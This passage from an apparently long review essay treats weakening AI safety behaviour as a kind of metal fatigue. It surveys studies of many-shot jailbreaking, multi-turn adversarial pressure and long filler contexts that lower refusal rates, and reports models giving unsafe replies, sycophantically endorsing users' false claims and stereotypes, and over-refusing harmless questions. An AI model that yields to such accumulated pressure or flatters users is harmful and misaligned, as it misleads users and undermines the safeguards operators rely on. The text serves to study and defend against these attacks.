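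GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without filler and about 40% with 200,000 random tokens after the task. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell instead, from about 80% without filler. Hadeliya and colleagues give its rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10% in their summary, but in their results section they describe it as half the original rate, which would be about 40%.

Either figure is a large fall in the refusal rate, but Grok 4 Fast also became much worse at carrying out tasks. Its score on harmless tasks dropped steeply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000, and its score on harmful tasks also dropped severely. An agent that can no longer carry out a task may neither complete it nor refuse it, so a lower refusal rate can reflect a general breakdown.

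The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals is also hard to attribute to greater caution. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered the extra refusals. The model refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its performance kept declining.

The other two models were steadier. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost about ten points on harmless tasks, and its refusal rate dipped slightly, then jumped near its context limit.

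The most dramatic figures also come from an unusual arrangement, with a huge block of meaningless text between the request and the reply. When Hadeliya and colleagues put the filler before the request, where earlier text sits in an ordinary conversation, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast both deteriorated more slowly. GPT-4.1-nano did best when the filler was coherent text and worst when it described other tasks, so text that competes with the request seems to do more harm than text that only takes up space.

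Some agents refused only after using a tool, and these late refusals became relatively more common in long contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. This is worrying even if the cause is confusion, because an agent may already have gathered information for a harmful task by the time it refuses.

### A hundred rounds in character

Coherent dialogue is closer to ordinary use than random tokens are. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 turns, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. The user either interviewed the character or asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each dialogue at evenly spaced points and asked the same test questions after each cut, so that only the preceding conversation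 varied. As a baseline, they did the same with models that had no character to play.

The models stayed in character less as both kinds of dialogue went on, and the decline was faster when the user wanted practical help. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from those expected of the character and towards the baseline's. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished replies in character from ordinary replies had fallen by 41%. None of the dialogues came close to filling a model's context. Larger models stayed in character better, though even the largest declined somewhat.

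Safety changed in the other direction. Models playing a character were at first more willing than the baseline to answer unsafe questions, but they refused more of them as the dialogue went on and approached the baseline. In the interviews, they also became more likely to refuse harmless questions. Gemma 3 27B, playing Mary Sibley, at first answered a question about how to stage a massacre for a television show, but refused it after 102 rounds.

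Results for instruction following were mixed. In the interviews, the quality of answers to general instructions rose towards the baseline. In the practical dialogues it rose and then fell. It also fell in the models without a character, which had no role to lose, so the late decline must have another cause. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that a series of unrelated tasks pulls a model towards shifting aims. On a stricter test of exact requirements, such as using four different conjunctions, accuracy declined gradually in the practical dialogues and showed no clear trend in the interviews. Most of these changes were too small to be statistically reliable.

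The way the characters faded closely fits the description of losing track, because behaviour moved to the baseline but not past it. The roles existed only in the context, and as they weakened, the habits from training took over. This made the models safer, because the roles had made them less safe. If an operator relied on a written instruction to make a model stricter than its training, the same fading would make the model less safe.

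### Rules in a policy file

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, studied how models follow written rules when no messages are hostile. Twelve models investigated a fault in a simulated web service. At turn 2 they read a policy file with eight rules, five prohibitions and three requirements, all about wording or format so that a program could check them exactly. From turn 6 the user only asked them to continue. At a chosen point between turn 5 and turn 25, the user requested a detailed summary of the incident, and the program checked the reply against the rules.

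Gamage's best-known result is that Mistral Large 3's observance of prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while it kept performing the required actions 100% of the time. The falling figures describe a single prohibition, the one on bullet points. The full results for the same model are less uniform:

| Rule for Mistral Large 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
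| Never use code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Never use headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Never write in the first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with a status label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit label | 100% | 93% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from 30 runs. The prohibitions on bullet points and code blocks, which models tend to use in technical summaries, failed most. The prohibition on the word "however", which is easy to avoid, held. A model's ordinary habits may therefore matter more than whether a rule prohibits or requires something.

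Results from other models do not support a general law about prohibitions either. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the rule on bullet points fell from 60% to 10%, but it also left out the required audit label in more than half of its replies at every length. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only two of its 363 runs. The share of runs with at least one broken rule rose between turn 5 and turn 25 in seven of the 12 models, fell in three and did not change in two.

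Gamage attributes the failures to weaker attention to the policy as more text accumulates. The model's own earlier replies, which compete with the policy, could explain them equally well. If so, a bulleted list at turn 10 would encourage another at turn 16. The same tendency would help the model keep including the incident number, since each reply that contains it is an example for the next. Obeying a prohibition leaves no such visible example. Gamage accepts that the experiment cannot separate these explanations, and proposes repeating the late turns with the earlier replies rewritten to follow every rule.

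A second version of the experiment gives some reason to prefer the explanation from competing text, at least for Mistral Large 3. It added descriptions of 20 more tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. At turn 5, compliance with the bullet-point rule was 50% with the extra text and 73% without it. After that the extra text made little difference, with compliance in both versions at 53% at turn 10, 37% at turn 13 and 20% at turn 25. If the amount of text were decisive, compliance should have stayed lower in the longer version. The evidence conflicts, however, because across all the models the number of tokens predicted failure and the turn number did not.

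If competing text is the cause, the process resembles a growing crack even though nobody is applying pressure. It is unknown whether this process would affect serious security rules. Gamage argues that a ban on bullet points has the same structure as a ban on revealing passwords, but did not test a password ban. The models also received the policy as a file rather than in the standing instructions at the start of the context, which developers often train models to prioritize.

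### Weaker attention and the Fatigue Index

A language model draws on earlier text through attention. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. A longer context therefore leaves a smaller average weight for each token, including those in the instructions.

Gamage could not observe these weights, because the models ran on their providers' servers. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, measured them in openly available models. With 1,446 tokens of context, attention to the beginning of the prompt was close to zero throughout the reply, while with 192 tokens it was much higher. They then combined attention with two other signals into a score from 0 to 1, which they call the Fatigue Index:

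Fatigue Index = 0.40 × loss of attention + 0.35 × abnormal entropy + 0.25 × drift

Loss of attention rises as the model gives less weight to the prompt. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, and it counts as abnormal when it falls outside a fixed range. Drift is the distance between the model's current internal state, represented as a list of numbers, and its state at the end of the prompt.

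The index works mainly as a detector of repetitive text. Marwah and colleagues examined nine models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, and ran most tests on OPT-2.7B, which is far smaller than current systems. Replies were at most 120 tokens long. On one set of questions, the index gave a highly repetitive reply a higher score than a less repetitive one about 98% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that part of this success follows from the index's design, because entropy is one of its ingredients and repetitive text usually has low entropy. Loss of attention has the largest weight in the formula, but on its own it scored the more repetitive reply higher only 31% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Drift is also an uncertain sign of damage, since the internal state should change as a reply moves on to new content.

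Marwah and colleagues call "cognitive fatigue" an analogy and warn that a high score on their index does not mean a reply is unsafe. For example, Llama 2 13B Chat fell into stock refusals, whose low entropy resembles the signs of fatigue. The index tracks a single reply as it grows. It does not involve repeated loads or test whether the model keeps to its intended behaviour, so it provides no evidence that alignment wears down.

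Interfering with attention is a stronger test than observing it. When Du and colleagues blocked all attention to the filler, leaving the model only the relevant text to use, accuracy still fell. The filler could no longer dilute attention, but it still increased the distance between the facts and the question. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dongre and colleagues cut off a model's attention to its instructions during a long dialogue. Llama and Qwen models failed however complex the goal was, while a Mistral model kept some of the behaviour but lost more of it with more complex goals. The Mistral model may have been continuing the pattern of its earlier replies, which would mean that a conversation can preserve good behaviour as well as bad.

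### Lost place and "fatigue capacity"

A model can also lose its place in a long reply. Kutomanov built a task that makes such errors visible. The model receives a text of random words and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another, and must copy the text with all the replacements made. Kutomanov varied the length of the text, the number of rules and the density of replacements separately. Kutomanov's earlier study, *Instruction Capacity* (2026), used the same task to estimate how many rules a model can follow, but checked only whether the right replacement was in the right position.

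The newer study lines up each reply with the correct answer, word by word, and separates three kinds of error. The model may skip or repeat words and so lose its place, it may keep its place but apply a rule wrongly, or it may apply a rule to a word that should have stayed the same. The share of positions at which it has kept its place is

P = (c + w) / (c + w + o + i)

where c is the number of correct words in matched positions, w the number of wrong words in matched positions, o the number of words left out and i the number of extra words. A wrong word in the right position therefore does not lower P.

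The separation showed that most of what had looked like declining adherence to the rules in the earlier data was a failure to keep track of the text. For GPT-4o mini, at most 16% of the apparent failures to follow a rule were wrong replacements made in the right place. The rest occurred because the model lost its place or because the older method could not match the lines of a damaged reply. Where the model had kept its place, it broke a rule only 5% of the time.

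Kutomanov defines "fatigue capacity" as the reply length, in words, at which the probability of keeping place or applying a rule correctly falls to one half. Estimates marked "projected" lie beyond the measured range.

| Model | Keeps its place | Applies the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13,515 (projected) | 18,382 (projected) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53,647 (projected) | 169,628 (projected) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61,997 (projected) | 4,524 |
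| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | no limit found | 932 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29,156 (projected) | 842 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 84,432 (projected) | 39,459 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 8,758 | 197 |

The two columns rank the models differently, and newer models do not always last longer. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite kept its place better than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in longer texts, but it applied its rules reliably only over a much shorter reply.

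Of the two studies that use the word "fatigue", Kutomanov's is closer to the engineering sense, because it measures how long a model can keep repeating the same small operation. But its fatigue capacity is the point where half of the operations go wrong, whereas a metal's fatigue life ends at the first break. The capacity therefore resembles a safe-response rate of 50% rather than the end of survival, and the first mistake will usually come much earlier.

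The study also shows that a single unit of load is hard to define. Denser replacements made every model more likely to lose its place, and the odds rose at least a hundredfold from the rarest replacements to the densest. But in both Gemini models, the same change lowered the odds of applying a rule wrongly, by a factor of about six in one and 78 in the other. An S-N curve for this task would need a different load scale for each kind of error. Even a precise curve would describe reliability at copying rather than the strength of a refusal, because a list of random words doesn't pressure a model to misbehave.

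### Evidence from newer models

These experiments mostly used small models or models that their developers have since replaced. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of tool-using agents on long tasks, includes the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed only 2% of unsafe tasks, the lowest rate in the comparison. Unsafe actions often came after several steps that looked safe. Agents sometimes refused at first but did not keep refusing, which was uncommon in the strongest models and much more common in weaker ones. But later steps of a task also differ in content from earlier ones, so these results do not isolate the effect of length.

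Repeated runs of the same tasks offer a clue about the cause. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3% of tasks in a single run and on 8% at least once in five runs. For the older GPT-4o, the rates were 23% and 42%. If every run of every task had carried the same independent risk, the five-run rates would have been about 14% and 73%. The failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, as expected from a mixture of weak and strong cases. To find out whether length makes the weak cases weaker, a tester would have to rerun the same tasks with harmless text added before them, and use harmless tasks to check that the agent can still do its work.

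## Many examples in a single prompt

Extra text in a prompt can steer a model as well as distract it. Language models pick up patterns from their context, which researchers call in-context learning. Given a list of English words with their French translations, a model will usually translate the next word, even without being told to. If a prompt contains many examples of an assistant behaving badly, a model may continue that pattern, and it generally becomes more likely to do so as the number of examples grows. Examples are easy to count, so this seems like a good opportunity to draw something like an S-N curve for a language model.

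### The power law of 2024

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues reported the measurements that began this line of research. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its safety training should prevent. They gave Claude 2.0 up to 256 examples before a final request. On the tasks they tried, which included requests for violent or deceitful content, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. On questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give the unwanted answers.

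Counting harmful replies reveals little while they are still very rare. The team therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful reply, and took the negative logarithm. This number is zero when the reply is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely, so it serves as a measure of resistance. On average it followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

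resistance = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, α sets how steeply resistance falls, and K is the floor it approaches. When K is zero, the points lie on a straight line on a log-log plot.

The slope matters more than the starting level, as an example with invented values shows. If C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is zero, the probability of the harmful reply is 0.0045% after one example, 8% after 16 and 54% after 256. Doubling C raises the number of examples needed to reach 54% from 256 to 1,024. Halving α instead raises it to 65,536.

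Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, changed only the starting level. Anil and colleagues tracked the curve through ordinary safety training and found that C rose while α did not fall. They got the same result when they trained models specifically to reply well after up to ten bad examples and tested them with about 30. Both kinds of training made a harmful reply less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but each added example still eroded resistance at the same rate as before.

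The team found similar power laws on harmless tasks, such as general-knowledge questions, and steeper slopes in larger models of the Claude 2.0 family. The ability that makes a model vulnerable here may therefore be the same one that lets it learn useful tasks from examples. If so, a developer could not simply remove it.

### Better training and newer models

Later work contradicts the finding that training cannot change the slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and others containing many bad examples followed by a good reply. On three of their four test sets, resistance stopped falling as examples were added, and on the fourth it fell more slowly. The model could still learn a harmless number task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before.

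The contrast is clearest in a test where the examples showed an assistant insulting the user. The table gives the share of the model's own replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated as appropriate.

| Bad examples in the prompt | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 4 | 58% | 98% |
| 48 | 4% | 100% |

The two versions would have scored the same on a test without examples, although one failed almost every time under a load that barely affected the other.

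Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded because they trained on examples in more than one format. It may also matter that their training prompts contained up to 65 examples, more than the 48 in their longest test, while Anil and colleagues trained on short prompts and tested on longer ones. So it is unclear whether the protection extends to prompts longer than those used in training. On the set where resistance still fell, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that failures would begin at about 256 examples, which would need a context four times as long as the model's.

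The number of examples may also be the wrong thing to count, because adding examples makes the prompt longer. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by packing different numbers of examples into contexts of the same length. In Llama and Qwen models, length predicted failure better than the number of examples did, and harmful content mattered surprisingly little. The failure rate often rose, fell and rose again as the context grew, which no single power law can describe. Most of these prompts also included an instruction that encouraged misbehaviour, so the examples were not the only thing pushing the models to fail.

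Newer models differ widely in how much examples in a prompt affect them. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few examples of reckless advice in one field lead a model to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. With eight examples of bad financial advice, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time. When the same advice appeared as documents to consult, with no suggestion that an assistant should behave that way, the rate was 0.6%. For Grok 4.1, the rates were 10.9% and zero. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no effect, but with only 32 replies per condition, the test could have missed a rate of several per cent.

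Gemini's rate of bad behaviour was about 40% with two, four or eight examples of financial advice, but it fell to 27% with 16 and 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this comparison, so they cannot tell whether the number, the length or the particular examples caused the decline. They also measured whether bad behaviour spread to new subjects, whereas Anil and colleagues mostly measured whether a model continued the behaviour in the examples. Even so, the result suggests that the 2024 curves may not describe every later model.

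### The likeness to Basquin's law

Basquin's law and the 2024 power law from Anil and colleagues both give straight lines on logarithmic axes, but they relate different quantities. Basquin's law relates the size of a load to the number of repetitions that break a part. Anil and colleagues increased the number of examples while keeping their kind fixed, and measured how likely a particular reply became, so their curve has no axis for load size. To draw a true S-N curve, a researcher would need examples of several strengths, measured independently of their effect, and would have to find how many of each it takes to make failure 50% likely.

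A shared shape would also be weak evidence of a shared cause, because many unrelated processes produce power laws, including repeated independent attempts at prompts of differing difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* fits power laws to repeated attempts to jailbreak Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models, although Llama 3 8B was an exception. According to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), the curve in such data eventually changes from a power law to an exponential, because any real test set has a hardest prompt that comes to dominate the average.

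Anil and colleagues derived power laws from two simplified models of how a network copies patterns from its context, neither of which involves damage. Their data also cover only 1 to 256 examples, a range over which several different formulas can look equally straight on a log-log plot.

### Examples as evidence

The Bayesian account, named after the rule for updating probabilities in light of evidence, explains one of those alternatives. Training data contain many kinds of text, including dialogues in which an assistant behaves well and others in which it behaves badly. On this account, a model's reply depends on how probable each kind of text is given the context, and every example in the prompt is evidence about which kind the context belongs to.

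The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the odds before any examples. Each example multiplies them by a factor, namely how much likelier that example is in a text with a badly behaved assistant than in one with a well-behaved assistant. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds after n examples = log prior odds + evidence from example 1 + … + evidence from example n

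With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.718, and 0.1 nat multiplies them by about 1.105.

Suppose the prior odds of a badly behaved assistant are one in a million, or −13.8 nats, and each example adds 0.1 nat. The odds become even after about 138 examples (13.8 / 0.1). If safety training makes the prior odds a thousand times smaller, reaching even odds takes only 6.9 more nats, or about 69 more examples, for a total of about 207.

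| Examples | Probability of bad behaviour, prior odds of one in a million | Probability of bad behaviour, prior odds of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 50 | 0.015% | 0.000015% |
| 92 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 138 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 184 | 99% | 9% |
| 207 | 99.9% | 49% |

The probability climbs from 1% to 99% between 92 and 184 examples. Every example contributes the same amount of evidence, although the change looks like a sudden collapse. A tester who stopped at 50 examples would probably see no failures.

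Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found S-shaped curves of this kind. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fitted a personality, such as a narcissistic one. They also adjusted the model's internal state directly, which in their account changes the prior odds, and the curve shifted left or right as expected. Their formula's predictions for settings left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. However, the formula describes averages over many prompts, and they tested only small models.

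A good fit does not prove that models reason in a Bayesian way. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared a Bayesian formula with a power law on seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and 0.168 for the power law, a difference that was not statistically significant. They explicitly say they have not shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

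Their formula does help interpret the effect of training. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The training had lowered the prior odds of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought that behaviour back. Anil and colleagues likewise found that training raised the starting level but did not change the slope.

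Ackerman and Panickssery's training appears to have reduced the evidence each example carries. In the worked case, halving that evidence to 0.05 nat would double the number of examples needed, from 138 to 276. If each example carried no evidence, no number would be enough, and the examples would resemble loads below a metal's fatigue limit. Tests with 48 examples cannot show that such a limit exists.

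### A sum like Miner's rule

The Bayesian sum closely resembles Miner's rule. In the worked case, each example uses up 1/138 of the margin between the prior odds and even odds. Examples with twice as much evidence use up 1/69 each. A prompt with 60 of the weaker examples and 39 of the stronger ones therefore reaches even odds, because 60/138 + 39/69 = 1. As in Miner's rule, the order of the examples makes no difference. Evidence can also count in the other direction, unlike damage in Miner's rule, so examples of good behaviour should restore some of the margin.

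Measured curves depart from this simple sum because later examples add less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues found that the total evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples:

total evidence = g × n^p, with p below 1

Here g is the evidence from the first example. If p is 0.5 and the odds still become even at 138 examples, the first example adds about 1.2 nats and the 138th only about 0.05. Each example then uses up a smaller fraction of the margin than the one before, whereas Miner's rule requires that fraction to be fixed. A smaller prior also gives more protection than it would if every example added the same evidence. Making the prior a thousand times smaller moves the point of even odds from 138 examples to 311, compared with 207 under equal evidence.

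This pattern is the reverse of a growing crack, where each cycle does more damage than the last. The probability of failure can still rise sharply in the middle of the curve, but only because a small change in log odds changes the probability most when the odds are nearly even.

Some results do not fit even the modified sum. Gemini's rate of misaligned answers fell as Liu and colleagues added examples, which should not happen if evidence only accumulates. A long run of reckless advice might be evidence of something else, such as an attempted attack, which the model has been trained to refuse. The Bayesian account can accommodate this by adding another kind of text to the calculation. But if researchers may add a new kind of text whenever a result doesn't fit, the account can fit almost any result and loses much of its value as an explanation.

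### One load made of many parts

Anil and colleagues sent all the examples as a single query, and the model replied once. The bad replies in the prompt were written in advance, so the tested model had made no earlier concessions that could grow into larger ones. The load also did not come off between examples. The experiment resembles a static test in which each trial uses a new specimen and a heavier weight. It measures the effect of the total amount of pressure in the context, with no history of repeated loading.

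On this reading, a failure after 256 examples is an overload. Each example is small, but together they make the prompt a heavy load, and a test with one small example only measures resistance to a lighter one. This still matters for safety because a single-prompt rating whose prompts are too light can miss the weakness, even if nothing in the model wears out.

The effect of warnings also fits this reading better than it fits fatigue. With 205 examples in the prompt, Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies to 61% of requests in one category. When Anil and colleagues placed written warnings before and after the prompt, the rate fell to 2%. Liu and colleagues obtained a similar result with Gemini 3.1 Pro, on prompts that included instructions to continue the bad pattern. They used a system message, which carries more authority than a user's text, to tell the model to treat the examples as untrusted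 evidence. In each of four tests, the rate fell to zero from between 40% and 56%. The examples were all still in the context but no longer had the same effect, whereas a fatigue crack weakens metal regardless of any warning.

The case against fatigue is not quite complete, however. A model processes a prompt from beginning to end, so its internal representation of a late example can depend on the earlier ones. The first examples might make the model more sensitive to later ones, even without any replies in between.

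### What shuffling would reveal

A researcher could test for this by giving a model the same examples in many orders, always followed by the same request. If only the total dose matters, every order should give the same result, but if the history matters too, some orders should do more harm than others, as they do in metal.

The main many-shot experiments do not show whether the order of the examples matters. Anil and colleagues put their examples in random order, and Kim and colleagues averaged each result over five random orders. Both choices prevent one unusual order from distorting a result, but they also hide any difference between orders.

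Evidence from ordinary tasks is mixed on whether the order of examples matters. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), rearranging 12 examples left the average result unchanged. Some parts of the network gave more weight to late examples, but others cancelled this out. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that rearranging examples changed accuracy about as much as choosing different ones. For GPT-5 Nano, the typical variation was 2.3 percentage points from order and 2.0 from choice. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that as examples accumulate, order matters less in simple tasks and more in tasks where the examples include step-by-step reasoning.

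*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out that any consistent effect of order rules out an exact Bayesian sum, though the sum may still be a good approximation on average. An order effect alone would not establish wear, because a model might simply give more weight to whatever it read last. A researcher could test this by keeping the last 20 examples fixed and shuffling only the earlier ones. If putting mild examples before strong ones still gave consistently different results from the reverse order, a preference for recent text could not easily explain the difference, and the earlier examples would have changed the effect of those that followed.

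## A user who keeps pressing

A user asking for the same thing turn after turn is much more like the repeated loading that causes metal fatigue than a single prompt full of examples is, because the model has to respond to each request. A model that withstands content in a single prompt may still fail when a user spreads it over many turns, and the reverse is also possible.

### Fifty-one replies to the same demand

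Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three models with publicly available weights: GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Llama-3.2-3B from Meta and Gemma-4-26B from Google. Each conversation began with a request either for specialised medical advice that should come from a professional, such as medication doses, or for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played the user and kept pursuing the original aim. Another model, Llama Guard 4, classified every reply as safe or unsafe.

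In the short experiment, Salmani and Lewis grew ten trees of conversations for each model and request. Each conversation split in two at every turn, because the speaker produced two alternative messages. A tree ended when the model had replied six times, which gave 2,048 complete conversations. They call this point depth 11 because they count the user's messages as well as the model's replies. In the long experiment, they ran 2,500 conversations for each model and request without splitting them, up to depth 101, when the model had replied 51 times. Conversations continued after an unsafe reply, so the results give a true safe-response rate at each depth.

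| Model and request | Safe replies at depth 1 | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. The safe-response rate fell by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, and by only 16 to 23 points over the next 45 replies.

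The number of conversations is large, but the samples are uneven. Each tree contains only two first replies, so the depth-1 figures in the short experiment rest on 20 replies each. Even a perfect score on 20 replies is compatible with a true failure rate of more than 10%. The 2,048 replies at the end of a tree also share much of their history, so one bad first reply can affect half of them. But neither problem could produce a decline this large in all six cases.

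### What a falling safe-response rate rules out

Something about the later turns must have made unsafe replies more likely. The safe-response rate would have stayed flat from the first reply to the fifty-first if every reply had the same independent chance of being unsafe, or if some conversations were weaker than others but none changed along the way.

However, this does not mean that the hazard rose. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of an unsafe reply whenever its previous reply was safe, and a 70% chance whenever its previous reply was unsafe. If the first reply is safe, the safe-response rate falls to 77% by the sixth reply and settles at 75%, while the hazard is 10% at every turn after the first. The safe-response rate keeps falling only because an unsafe reply makes the next reply more likely to be unsafe.

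Salmani and Lewis report averages at each depth and do not follow individual conversations, so their results could reflect a rising hazard, persistent failures or both. Permanent failures with a constant hazard would not fit the results. Llama's safe-response rate on the weapons request fell to 61% over five replies. At that pace, with no recoveries, it would have been below 1% by the fifty-first reply, but it was 44%. Either some conversations recovered or some were much more resistant than others.

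The design also does not establish what causes the decline. As a conversation continues, the context grows longer, and the user's demands and the model's concessions accumulate. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects. They had no comparison group of neutral conversations of the same length, so length alone could explain some of the decline.

The single automated judge is another weakness. Salmani and Lewis warn that a judge that reads the whole conversation may be influenced by its increasingly hostile content and reject a borderline reply at turn 50 that it would have accepted at turn 1. They mention comparing judgments made with and without the earlier conversation, but report no result. The simulated user was also a copy of the model under test, so each model faced a different user, and the table cannot be used to rank the models.

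### A mistaken user with 24 ways to argue

Measuring the hazard requires recording when each conversation first fails. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did this for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Claude Sonnet 5 played a sincere but mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns. It wrote one sentence at a time, chose from 24 tactics and had to add something new in every message.

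Each model took part in 100 conversations about a factual error, such as the belief that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and 100 about a stereotype. A conversation ended when the model collapsed, meaning it asserted the user's claim as a general truth in its own voice. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies and agreed with a human on 88 of 100 sampled.

By turn 25, the four commercial models had collapsed in 65% to 97% of the factual conversations and 20% to 62% of those about stereotypes. Tang and colleagues emphasise that collapse rates rose with length for every model, but a cumulative rate can never fall, so the rise alone doesn't show whether the models were weakening. The next table uses their figures to show, for each period, what share of the conversations still going at its start collapsed during it.

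| Model and subject | Turns 1–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, facts | 25% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, facts | 42% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, facts | 50% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, facts | 51% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, stereotypes | 0% | 10% | 2% | 7% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stereotypes | 9% | 7% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
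| DeepSeek V4 Pro, stereotypes | 30% | 23% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, stereotypes | 41% | 22% | 7% | 7% | 5% |

In the factual conversations, the first period includes two to eight cases per model in which it was wrong from the start. The last three figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro on facts are also unreliable, because only seven of those conversations lasted beyond turn 10.

Two rows show a clear early rise in risk. Gemini's collapse rate on facts increased from 51% in the first period to 86% in the second. GPT-5.6 Terra withstood every stereotype for five turns, then collapsed in ten conversations over the next five turns. If the risk had been equal on all nine turns after the opening question, the chance of all ten collapses falling in the last five would have been only about 0.3%. A fixed mixture of weak and strong cases cannot make the risk rise, so either something accumulated or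 the user's arguments became more forceful.

The risk fell in all eight rows from turns 6–10 to turns 11–15. The simplest explanation is that the vulnerable cases had already collapsed. A model could still wear down within individual conversations, but the high totals at turn 25 are not evidence that it grows steadily weaker.

The study also shows why the number of turns is a poor measure of load. On factual questions, the model's position weakened in 80% of turns where the user appealed to pity, but in only 15% of turns where the user claimed that everybody knew the answer. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so timing may account for some of this difference. Results also varied with the type of user. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by turn 5 in 50% of factual conversations when the user adapted to its replies, compared with 20% when the user followed a fixed script.

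Because of a technical restriction, three small Olmo models received only the ten most recent turns, so their context stopped accumulating turns partway through. Olmo3-7b-Instruct still collapsed in 33% of its remaining factual conversations in turns 11–15 and 35% in turns 16–20, close to the 30% in turns 6–10. This suggests that its failures did not depend on a growing history. However, the mixture effect should have lowered the risk over this period, so gradual weakening within conversations could have offset it.

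### Refusals that became firmer

The most direct challenge to the idea of wear is *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. An attacking model, trained for the purpose, pursued five harmful aims against each for up to ten rounds. Three judges scored every reply from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

Four of the 15 conversations failed, three on the first message and one on the second. In the other 11, the scores varied at first and then settled at 1 or 2 by rounds 6 to 10. Owiredu-Ashley found no gradual rise towards compliance and suggests that the models may have detected persistent hostile intent and refused more firmly.

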